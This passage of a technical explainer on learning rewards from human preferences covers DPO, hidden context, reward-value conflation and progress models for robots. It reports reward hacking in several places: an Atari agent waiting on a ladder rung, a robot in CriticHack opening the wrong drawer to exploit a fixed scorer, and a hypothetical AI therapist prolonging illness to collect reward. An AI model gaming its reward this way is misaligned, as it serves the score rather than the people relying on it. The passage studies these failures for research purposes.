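Training people to follow a model is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to calculate regret and another to calculate partial return, with ten people in each group, and gave them practice with feedback. Both groups followed their model significantly better than an untrained group did. The learned rewards also improved for the regret group but got worse for the partial return group, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial return.

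The training carried over only partly to a new game with different rewards. The choices of people trained on partial return still matched it better than the untrained group's did, but those of people trained on regret matched regret no better than the untrained group's. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired them, and these people reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already matched regret better than trained people matched partial return.

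The easiest intervention is to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had a smaller effect that was not significant, with nine people per group.

In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers tried to get people to judge clips by their rewards and the change in value from start to end by asking which path they would prefer "to start with". The answers instead moved significantly towards the regret model, so a small change in wording can push people towards a model the researcher didn't intend.

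None of these experiments tried to teach people bootstrapped return, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave to future work. They also suggest collecting separate answers for different models. Answers based on partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

When moves always succeed, a researcher can avoid choosing between the three models by showing clips of equal length with the same start and end. In the hall, one clip could go to the door and back, and the other to the passage and back. The values at both ends cancel, so all three models make the same prediction. A person who likes the pictures in the passage will pick the second clip, whatever they believe about the kitchen. But shaping also cancels between such clips, so the researcher cannot use them to tell the bare rule about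 the kitchen from the table of advantages.

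## What comparisons within one context leave open

When people compare two answers from a language model, both answers usually respond to the same prompt. The reward then has two inputs, the prompt x and the answer y, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. Take any function f of the prompt alone and add it to the reward. The new gap is

[r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

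so every choice probability stays the same. The algebra is no different if x is an instruction, a user or a goal.

Suppose two answers earn 2 and 1 under one prompt, and two other answers earn 12 and 11 under another. In each case people pick the better answer 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73 per cent of the time. They would do the same if the rewards were 2 and 1 under both prompts, so we can't tell the two situations apart, however much of this data we collect.

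Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). They prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same best policy. The model doesn't choose its prompts, so a bonus for a particular prompt doesn't favour any answer over another.

Comparing or adding scores from different prompts causes problems. A company might pass a question to a human whenever the model's best answer scores below 5. Whether that rule catches one or both of the prompts above depends entirely on f. A developer can compare two models' average scores on the same prompts, because f cancels, but can't conclude from the scores that either model is better at cooking questions than at legal ones. Adding up the scores in a conversation causes problems too, because a longer conversation includes more offsets.

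Some developers shift the rewards so that they average zero for every prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues mention. Both pairs in the example then score 0.5 and −0.5. This convention makes a prompt with two excellent answers look the same as a prompt with two dreadful ones. Without it, each prompt's offset depends on how the network happens to generalise, and the comparisons provide no check on it. If the context is a goal, the comparisons, like demonstrations, don't show which goal the person cares about more.

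### Steps in the middle of a task

Suppose the context is a state in the middle of a task, and people compare two possible next steps. Someone who judges a step by where it leads is comparing action values, so Q replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Unlimited comparisons then determine Q(s, a) up to an unknown offset b(s) for each state. The hall example has eight action values, and the comparisons fix five differences between them, leaving one unknown offset each for the hall, the door and the passage.

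Demonstrations left the same three numbers free, because the logarithm of a softmax choice probability is also Q minus something that depends only on the state. The match is exact. With the floor plan, we can turn action values into rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the next place. An offset of b(s) in the action values raises V(s) by b(s) as well, so the result is

r(s, a) + b(s) − γE[b(s′)],

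which is the family of rewards that fit demonstrations. Comparisons do make rare steps easier to measure. Asked about the passage, people would pick "back" over "forward" 69 per cent of the time, although they almost never go forward there themselves. But the researcher still learns nothing about the offsets.

A program may skip the conversion and use the fitted scores directly as rewards. The offsets then matter a great deal, because the robot's steps determine its next state. If the offset is −V, the scores are the advantages, staying at the door gives a reward of −0.1 a step, and the robot goes into the kitchen. If the offset is zero, the scores are the action values. Staying at the door then gives 0.9 a step, or 9 in total, against 1 for going into the kitchen, so the robot never enters. Both sets of scores fit people's answers equally well. The same problem can affect a chatbot whose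 replies influence what the user asks next.

### The value that DPO leaves out

Developers commonly tune a language model to earn a high reward while staying close to an earlier version of itself, the reference model. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For each prompt, the best policy is

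π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers to that prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore puts only the first term into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of a reward, and adjusts the language model until the formula fits people's choices. DPO doesn't require training a separate reward model, and the implied reward is the first term alone.

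The missing term is a value, the most reward that any policy can achieve on that prompt after subtracting the penalty. If β = 1 and the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, rewards of 2 and 1 make the missing term 1.62 and the implied rewards 0.38 and −0.62. Rewards of 12 and 11 raise the missing term to 11.62 but leave the implied rewards unchanged. DPO therefore stores something close to an advantage, meaning how good an answer is relative to the reward expected on that prompt.

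Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the same reasoning to each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics simply append it. There is no discounting. They show that a model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into token probabilities, are the action values for some reward. Adding a constant to all the logits at one point in the text doesn't change the probabilities, so here too each state has a free offset. For a DPO-trained model at the optimum,

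β log [π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the reward shaped with the value function as the potential, so each token's score includes the change in value that the token causes.

For example, a language model might write directions to the kitchen, with a reward of 1 if they lead there and 0 otherwise. The reference model begins with "left" or "right" equally often. Its directions are correct 80 per cent of the time after "left" and 20 per cent after "right". With β = 1, "left" scores 0.24 and "right" scores −0.32, although the person cares only about arriving. The rest of a correct set of directions scores 0.14 after "left" and 0.70 after "right", so both correct sets total 0.38.

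Rafailov and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the model learns from judgements of whole answers which tokens deserve credit. That is a fair claim about training, but the people who compared the answers never said how to divide the credit, and any potential that is zero at the end of the text would divide it differently without changing the choice probabilities. A researcher who reads the score for "left" as a liking for that word is therefore confusing value with reward.

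### When no set of scores fits

So far we have assumed that some set of scores fits people's choices exactly. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what a program learns when the Bradley–Terry model is false. They start with the choice probabilities, which are how often people prefer y to y′ in context x, for whatever reason.

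Scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly if, within each context, the winning and losing answers in the dataset are independent of each other. The right score for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition may fail badly if someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one.

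If no scores fit exactly, the program learns the ones whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by KL divergence. Each pair counts in proportion to how often people compared it, so the researcher's choice of pairs affects the result. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73 per cent of the time. If the three pairs appear equally often, the program gives all three answers the same score. If the researcher never shows C with A, the program learns scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. It predicts that people will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, but they do so 27 per cent of the time.

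More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices with the same best-fitting scores, but only one set followed the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores was 0.10 or less for both sets. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 points for the set that didn't. A learned reward can therefore stabilize as the data grow and still misdescribe how people choose.

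They also show that learning is more accurate when the gaps between scores are large and when the comparisons connect the answers well. In one experiment, they trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The model trained on SHP got 78.4 per cent of the test pairs right, compared with 74.0 per cent for the one trained on HH-RLHF, which has more comparisons about safety. The HH-RLHF model had larger gaps between its scores, but its comparisons were less well connected to the test answers. As is usual in such tests, each pair contained two answers to the same prompt, so a model could get every pair right even if its scores were shifted by an arbitrary amount from one prompt to another.

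### Contexts that nobody recorded

Even when the program knows the context, comparisons within it leave an offset undetermined. If the context is missing from the data, the program also has to merge people's different wants into a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward, such as who answered, what criterion they used or what goal they had in mind.

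In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while the rest gain 20. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 on average, yet 80 per cent of the choices go against it. If the others gain only 2, the average falls to −0.4, but the choices stay the same as long as everyone always picks what they prefer. No method can therefore tell from these choices whether mentioning the grant does more good than harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this kind of impossibility in general, even with unlimited comparisons.

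The usual method instead computes a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating another option picked at random. They show that this amounts to replacing each person's utilities with percentiles within that person's own range and then averaging. A percentile stays the same if all of someone's utilities rise by 10 or become ten times as large. The result therefore doesn't reflect each person's offset and scale, so it misses that some students need the grant badly.

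They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They then gave the reward models jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
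|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with the criterion hidden | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is to predict a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of one number, which can reveal that something is missing. In one version, the visible inputs explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two together.

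The range also allows a cautious score. When another version scored each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, it rated the harmful answer higher 13.4 per cent of the time, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without that caution, it did so 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary model trained on both datasets. The improvement therefore came from giving lower scores to answers on which the criteria might disagree, and the model still had no information about which criterion applied.

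### Giving the context to the reward

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, infer or specify a prompt's context before judging the answers. They note that two people agree on which answer is better only about 65 per cent of the time, and attribute much of the disagreement to prompts that don't say enough. The best answer to a medical question, for instance, may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

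Let Δ_z be the true gap between two answers in context z, and p(z | x) the probability of that context given the prompt. Hats mark the program's estimates. The error in the overall gap is then at most

Σ p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum measures errors in judging answers once the context is known, and the second measures errors in guessing the context. Suppose someone asks the robot for "the usual room", which means the kitchen with probability 0.8 and the study otherwise. Entering the kitchen is better than entering the study by 1 if the person means the kitchen and worse by 1 if they mean the study, so the true average gap is 0.6. A program that scores both cases perfectly but assigns them equal probability computes a gap of 0. Its error of 0.6 comes entirely from the second sum.

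A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which answer is better, but the context itself is harder to guess. Pitis and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which the context names the preferred answer. Judging is then trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the answer. A useful context has to apply to many comparisons, as a description of the user does.

To test whether models use context when judging answers, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which the preference between two answers flips when the context changes. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context favours the answer with verified nutritional facts and the other favours the answer about effects on the food industry. A model that ignores the context can do no better than chance on such pairs. Existing models used the context but sometimes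 gave it too little weight. A model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on these examples, judged answers in context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the ten times larger Llama 3 70B. The researchers could also infer a useful user profile from as few as 16 to 32 of a user's choices. They deliberately made the preferences easy to judge once the context was known, so the study mostly doesn't test harder cases, where people dispute what a context implies.

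Even when the context is stated, the reward can have a separate offset for every pairing of prompt and context. These offsets cancel when the program averages gaps over contexts, but differences in scale don't. The Bradley–Terry formula measures every gap relative to how erratically people choose. If people answer more carefully when the goal is the kitchen, the learned gaps for that goal will be larger, and people who want the kitchen will count for more in the average even though they don't want their room any more than the others do.

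### Rewards that ignore the context

A reward model can also take the context as input and barely use it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took a published reward model and replaced the prompt for each pair of answers with other prompts from the dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. Each pair of answers typically appears with only one prompt, so a model can fit the training data by learning which answers look good in general.

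They split the reward into a part that depends only on the answer and a part that also depends on the prompt. To measure the prompt-free gap between two answers, they find the number that, when subtracted from the gap under each prompt, makes the two answers equally likely to win on average over prompts. If the learned gap is 3 under one prompt and 1 under another equally likely one, the prompt-free gap is 2, and the remainder is +1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second. In the hall, the gap between entering the kitchen and entering the study should be 1 for one goal and −1 for the other, so the prompt-free gap should be 0. A program that saw mostly kitchen-seekers might learn a gap of 1 for both goals.

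During training, the program prioritises examples with a small prompt-free gap and puts the others back for later. Mao and colleagues first tried this on data in which the longer answer won 80 per cent of the time. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, rose from 50.6 to 55.8 per cent. They then created conflicting examples by adding a request for a very long or very short answer to some prompts and reversing the preference. Accuracy was 46.4 per cent with ordinary training and 51.6 per cent with their method, close to the 52.0 per cent they got by leaving out the conflicting examples. On 300,000 ordinary comparisons, their method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 72 to 82 per cent, while a rival method reached 77 per cent.

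These gains are substantial, but a reward's prompt-free part shouldn't always be small. Someone who dislikes robots in the passage dislikes them there whatever the goal, and a method that treats every such preference as prejudice may learn too little of that dislike. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that rewards may not split neatly into a sum, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score. Their method doesn't affect the offset f(x), because it uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

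### Data that connect the contexts

Richer answers about a single context don't reveal its offset either. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signs of preference strength, such as how quickly someone answers, to rank comparisons from strongest to weakest. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Preference strength reveals the size of the reward gap between two options, which could help put different contexts on the same scale, but adding the offset f(x) leaves every gap within a context unchanged.

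Asking people to rank three answers helps with hidden context. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that it is necessary when people differ in unrecorded ways. If half the people rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. Three-way rankings distinguish the two cases because nobody in the divided group puts B first, but they still compare answers within one context.

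The most direct solution is to compare across contexts. In the example with the two prompts, a researcher could ask people to compare the better answer to one prompt with the better answer to the other. If both are worth 2, the choices split evenly. If one is worth 2 and the other 12, the answer worth 2 wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. Such a lopsided result shows that the gap is large but gives a poor estimate of its size, so it is better to pair answers of similar quality. One such pair for each additional context is enough in principle. In the hall, two pairs connect the action values at all three places and leave only the harmless constant that also remained when the reward depended on places alone.

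Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt. They prove that, under certain conditions, people choose correctly more often when the answers come from different prompts, because those answers tend to differ more in quality. In one of their examples, people choose correctly 67.5 per cent of the time within a prompt. The same formula gives 72.5 per cent across prompts if average quality varies as much between prompts as answer quality varies within one. The result assumes that people can compare a poem with a tax calculation as reliably as they compare two poems, which seems doubtful. People may also judge how well each answer serves its own prompt rather than how much each outcome matters, which is what the researcher wants to know.

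Another solution is to include an outcome of known worth in every context. The robot might have a button that ends the episode with a reward of 0. If people at the door pick going forward over the button 73 per cent of the time, then going forward is worth 1, and the other action values at the door follow from it. For a chatbot, a refusal to answer could be the known outcome, but its worth varies between contexts, because refusing a dangerous request is better than refusing a harmless one. A mistake about the outcome's worth in one context shifts every score in that context by the same amount.

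Ratings on a common scale can determine the offsets and deal with hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting ratings by least squares recovers the average utility of each option. In the grant example, ratings of −1 and 20 average to 3.2, while ratings of −1 and 2 average to −0.4, so ratings distinguish the two cases, which choices could not. But all raters must use the same zero and unit in every context. If a rater gives full marks to the best step available in each place, going forward at the door and turning back in the passage get the same rating, and the scores are again advantages plus a constant.

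## Training on a reward that contains value

A score that contains value can still train a robot well, depending on how the training program uses it. The program can give the robot the score as a reward, add it to the true reward as a potential, or use it to pick the best action in each state. These uses can lead to very different behaviour, even when the score is exactly right.

### Three uses of one score

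Suppose a program has learned the correct values when the goal is the kitchen: 1 at the door, 0.9 in the hall, 0.81 in the passage, and 0 after the episode ends.

If the robot receives the value of each state it reaches as its reward, staying at the door earns 1 a step, or 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Entering the kitchen earns 0, because no reward comes after it. Adding the true reward of 1 for entering the kitchen doesn't make entering the better choice, since 1 is far less than 10.

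If the program uses these values as a potential, each step earns its advantage, as in the worked example. Staying at the door now earns −0.1 and entering the kitchen earns 0, so the robot goes in.

The program can also calculate r + γV(s′) − V(s) for every action and take the action with the largest result. With correct values, the robot again goes into the kitchen. But this method ignores later rewards, which matters if the values are wrong. Suppose the program gives the passage a value of 1.2 instead of 0.81. Going right from the hall then scores 0.18, against 0 for going left, so the robot goes right. In the passage, staying scores −0.12, going back −0.39 and going forward −1.2, so it never leaves. A robot that uses the same numbers as rewards but plans ahead still goes to the kitchen, because going right and staying there comes to −0.9, against 0 for going left and then forward.

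| Use of the score | Forward at the door | Stay at the door | With correct values | With the passage valued at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | waits at the door | waits in the passage |
| Potential | 0 | −0.1 | enters the kitchen | enters the kitchen |
| Advantage | 0 | −0.1 | enters the kitchen | waits in the passage |

However, a potential cannot replace the true reward. Without the reward of 1 for entering the kitchen, the robot has no reason to prefer the kitchen to the study.

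### How little conflation is enough

Learned rewards are rarely pure value, so it matters how much value a reward can contain before it trains the wrong behaviour. Marklund and colleagues study this for endless tasks without discounting, where they judge a policy by its average reward per step. The value V(s) is then the total by which the rewards from s onwards exceed that average under the best policy. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

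c r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

for some positive c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The definition allows for c and k because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change which policy has the highest average. The number β is the degree of conflation. It equals 1 when a program learns from one-step comparisons that people judge by where each clip ends.

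Their example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal, and a large number M at the terminal goal. In the common state, the action "move" takes the agent to the instrumental goal with small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

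Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. An agent that always moves needs 17 steps on average for a round trip, 15 of them in the common state. Each trip earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12, per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 at every step.

Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal has nearly the highest value despite having the lowest reward. With 13 per cent conflation, its learned reward is 0.87 × (−1) + 0.13 × 16.8 = 1.31. The round trip averages only 1.24 under the learned reward, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true average reward falls from 1.12 to −1.

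The agent switches at a conflation of about 12.6 per cent. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any degree of conflation, however slight, the agent chooses the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. When β = 1, M and ε don't need to be extreme. If ε is 1/15, the agent gets stuck whenever M is above 1.08.

They attribute this to two properties of the environment. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. This makes the true reward per step small, so even a modest score for waiting can exceed it. Second, other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average. The agent can wait in these states.

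The hall is similar, because the robot can enter the kitchen only once but can wait at the door forever. Suppose each step receives (1 − β) times its true reward plus β times the value of the state it leads to. Waiting at the door is then worth 10β and entering the kitchen is worth 1 − β, so the robot stops going in once β exceeds 1/11 (about 9 per cent). If the robot could instead stay in the kitchen and receive 1 for every step there, the kitchen would have a value of 10 and the door a value of 9, so even a robot rewarded only for value would go to the kitchen and stay.

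Marklund and colleagues say that their theorem covers only the three-state example. They expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The example therefore shows how bad the outcome can be, but gives no estimate of how often such outcomes occur.

Their main real example is from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stood on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, so the game has the same structure as the hall. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. The learned reward might favour short periods without washing, because these usually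 lead to recovery. The therapist could then collect more reward by repeating these short periods forever than by curing the patient, who would then leave.

### The case for scores that contain value

Many engineers put value into rewards deliberately, because a true reward can be very hard to learn from. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a signal for final success doesn't show whether an action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work. A dense score, which gives feedback at every step, can show the robot which parts of a failed attempt were worth repeating.

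Another argument comes from limited planning. Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis argued in 2010 that a designer should choose whichever reward leads the agent to best achieve the designer's goals. For an agent that can't plan perfectly, that reward may differ from those goals.

A robot that looks only one step ahead has to guess which way to go in the hall if its reward is the bare rule about the kitchen, which gives 0 for both left and right. If its reward is the action value instead, it gets 0.9 for left and 0.729 for right, then 1 for going forward at the door and 0.9 for staying, so it walks straight to the kitchen. But a robot that plans far ahead with the same reward stays at the door, as the previous section showed.

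The argument is sound when the designer knows the agent's limits. It also implies that a better planner may need a different reward, which is awkward for anyone who expects to keep improving the planner and reuse the same reward.

### Paying out advantages

Exact advantages avoid the problem at the door. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives a short proof. If the highest reward available in every state is 0, no plan can earn more than 0 in total, and a robot earns 0 by always taking an action with the highest reward. Choosing the best action one step at a time is therefore also the best long-run plan, whatever the discount factor, and finding it doesn't require reinforcement learning.

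Learned advantages have errors, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every advantage. Suppose the program learns a table of advantages for the kitchen in which every entry is 0.2 too high. Staying at the door now earns 0.1 a step, or 1 in total, while going forward earns 0.2, so the robot stays outside. If every entry is instead 1 too low, each extra step lowers the robot's total. A robot in the passage then loses 1.81 by walking into the study and 2.71 by going round to the kitchen, so it enters the wrong room to end the episode sooner. A robot that only compares actions within a state goes to the kitchen in both cases, because the constant is the same for every action.

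The paper tested this in simulation by comparing two ways of using learned advantages: using them as rewards, or always taking the action with the largest advantage. A robot rewarded with advantages would never finish if any loop, meaning a path that returns to its starting place, had a positive total advantage, and would always finish if every loop's total was negative. The two methods' results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those. In the other two, both methods were nearly optimal.

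A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of an episode, with every extra step earning 0. This moved the largest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Compared with acting directly on the largest advantage, using the learned advantages as the reward was then "worse but not catastrophically so". A standard learning program also needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward, and less still with the exact advantages.

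The paper applies the same idea to chatbots. Developers often tune a model on the score of each reply without adding up the scores over a conversation. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0, which is correct if the score is an advantage but would be strange if it were a reward.

### Progress models for robots

Robotics researchers now commonly get dense feedback from a progress model, which scores how far a task has advanced towards a given goal. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model needs the goal as an input because the same image can show different amounts of progress in different tasks. A robot at the door is close to the kitchen but far from the study. Progress is therefore much more like value than reward, and the score depends on the floor plan.

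VIP, an early example from 2022, learned from human videos to represent images as points. The distance between the current image and a goal image reflects how reachable the goal is, and a robot can learn from that distance. LIV followed in 2023 and also accepts goals in words. Many later models instead label each frame of a successful demonstration with the fraction of the time that has passed, so a two-step walk to the kitchen gives 0 in the hall, 0.5 at the door and 1 in the kitchen.

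Robometer (2026) takes a video and an instruction and estimates the progress in each frame and the probability of success. It can also judge which of two attempts is better. Its training data contain more than a million robot attempts, including failures.

Labels based on time keep rising even when a robot drops something. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by marking events in recordings of real robots. If a cup slips from the gripper and the robot later picks it up again, the annotation only needs to record that there was less progress after the drop than before it or after the recovery, not what percentage of the task was complete. Training penalises the model unless its score after the drop is lower than its scores before the drop and after the recovery by at least a set margin. Time labels from successful attempts set the overall scale of the scores.

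Nie and colleagues then use the score p as a potential:

reward for the step = true reward + γp(next) − p(now),

with a potential of zero at the end. For the walk to the kitchen, a progress score of 0.5 at the door reproduces the harmless bonus from the worked example.

The table compares policies trained on the true reward alone with policies that also received a progress score. It shows average success rates on 40 simulated tasks, and on two groups of three real tasks after 30 minutes of training.

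| Training signal | Simulated tasks | Inserting plugs and similar parts | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward alone | 44.4% | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 48.0% | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 62.5% | 60.0% | 90.0% |

These are large gains, but dense feedback doesn't always help. In two of the four groups of simulated tasks, policies trained with Robometer or with another progress model, Robo-Dopamine, did worse than those trained on the true reward alone. A potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still steer a learner toward worse actions during training.

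A separate test shows why both kinds of label matter. A model that continued training only on the ordering of events put 59 per cent of frames from failed attempts in the right order, but its scores varied by just 0.002 over a typical attempt, which is too little to guide a robot. Adding time labels reduced the share of correctly ordered frames to 54 per cent, but the robots learned better, so the model was useful as a potential despite its low accuracy on these difficult cases.

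*PF-RL* (Qing, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses progress as an advantage instead. The program represents the current image and the goal image as points, and learns to make the distance between them match the number of moves remaining. A move is a short sequence of actions, and its advantage is −1 plus the reduction in distance. A move scores 0 if it takes the robot from three moves away to two, and −1 if it leaves the robot three moves away. The program then gives more weight to moves with higher scores.

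Because each score affects only its own move, the robot can't collect credit by waiting. But a mistake in the distance doesn't cancel out later, whereas it would with a potential. In simulation, Qing and colleagues add a separate score for whether the whole attempt succeeded, which partly protects the program from such mistakes.

### Following the clock instead of the task

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The evaluators included specialised reward models and general models that can interpret images. People had marked when each part of a task was complete and when the robot undid it.

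The best evaluators judged finished attempts well. They gave their highest final score to the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, whereas a random choice would pick that attempt less than half the time.

They were much worse at following a task as it happened. Robometer detected 26 per cent of the moments when a task went backwards, and GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36 per cent when it compared pairs of images. One version of Robo-Dopamine detected about half, but five out of six of its alarms were false. In one video, a robot putting away books knocked over the shelf. Of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted, only five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two finished with higher scores than before.

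Liang and colleagues looked at videos of attempts that lost progress at some point or ended unfinished. For nearly two thirds of the evaluators, the score matched elapsed time better than the state of the task in most of these videos. A common test misses this problem because it measures whether scores rise over time in successful attempts. A clock that ignored the video scored a perfect 1 on that test. RoboReward scored 0.81 but detected only 4 per cent of the setbacks.

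A score that only tracks elapsed time gives the robot no useful guidance when used as a potential, but it does no lasting harm if the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode. When used as a reward, the same score encourages the robot to take longer.

None of the evaluators could report that the camera had missed the important part of the scene. They also had trouble recognizing when an object had been put in the wrong place. Unlike dropping a cup, which looks like a setback, putting it on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

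### Training against a fixed score

Robots can learn to exploit this kind of mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward and keeping Robometer fixed during training. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When they instead used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and upper-drawer failures by only 1.6.

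Robometer had seemed accurate before training. Given one success and one failure from the robot's early attempts, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved very little. When the failed attempt ended with the upper drawer open, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

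A simplified calculation shows why both outcomes became more common. The previous section's formula for a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's initial probability by the exponential of its score divided by the penalty strength. Suppose 17 per cent of attempts succeed, 14 per cent open the wrong drawer and the rest achieve little. Suppose also that the first two outcomes each score 0.8, the rest score 0.2 and the penalty strength is 0.5. After training, 33 per cent of attempts succeed and 27 per cent open the wrong drawer. Both outcomes replace low-scoring attempts, so a failure can become more common even if it scores no higher than success.

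The same thing happened on a physical robot. After training with Robometer, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of trials, up from 8 per cent. Success also rose, from 11 to 18 per cent, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the problem.

This error differs from conflation because Robometer misidentifies the outcome the instruction specifies. Using the score as a potential would help only if the robot also had a reliable signal of success. The simulator provides that signal, but a robot in someone's kitchen may not have it.

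The calculation also suggests checking, before training, whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this test on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube, to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two. They also removed the credit for opening the wrong drawer by redrawing each attempt's images before scoring it, with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. Success still rose by 14.1 points with this change, but it requires knowing where all the objects were.

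### Rewards for steps of reasoning

The same questions apply to language models that solve problems step by step. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. People can label the steps by hand, but this is expensive, so developers often have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and label the step by how often the answer is right. The resulting score is a value, because it estimates the chance of eventual success.

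Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should instead be the change in that chance. If one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising start and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor start, ranking them by final chance of success may favour the first, although the second contributed more to its solution.

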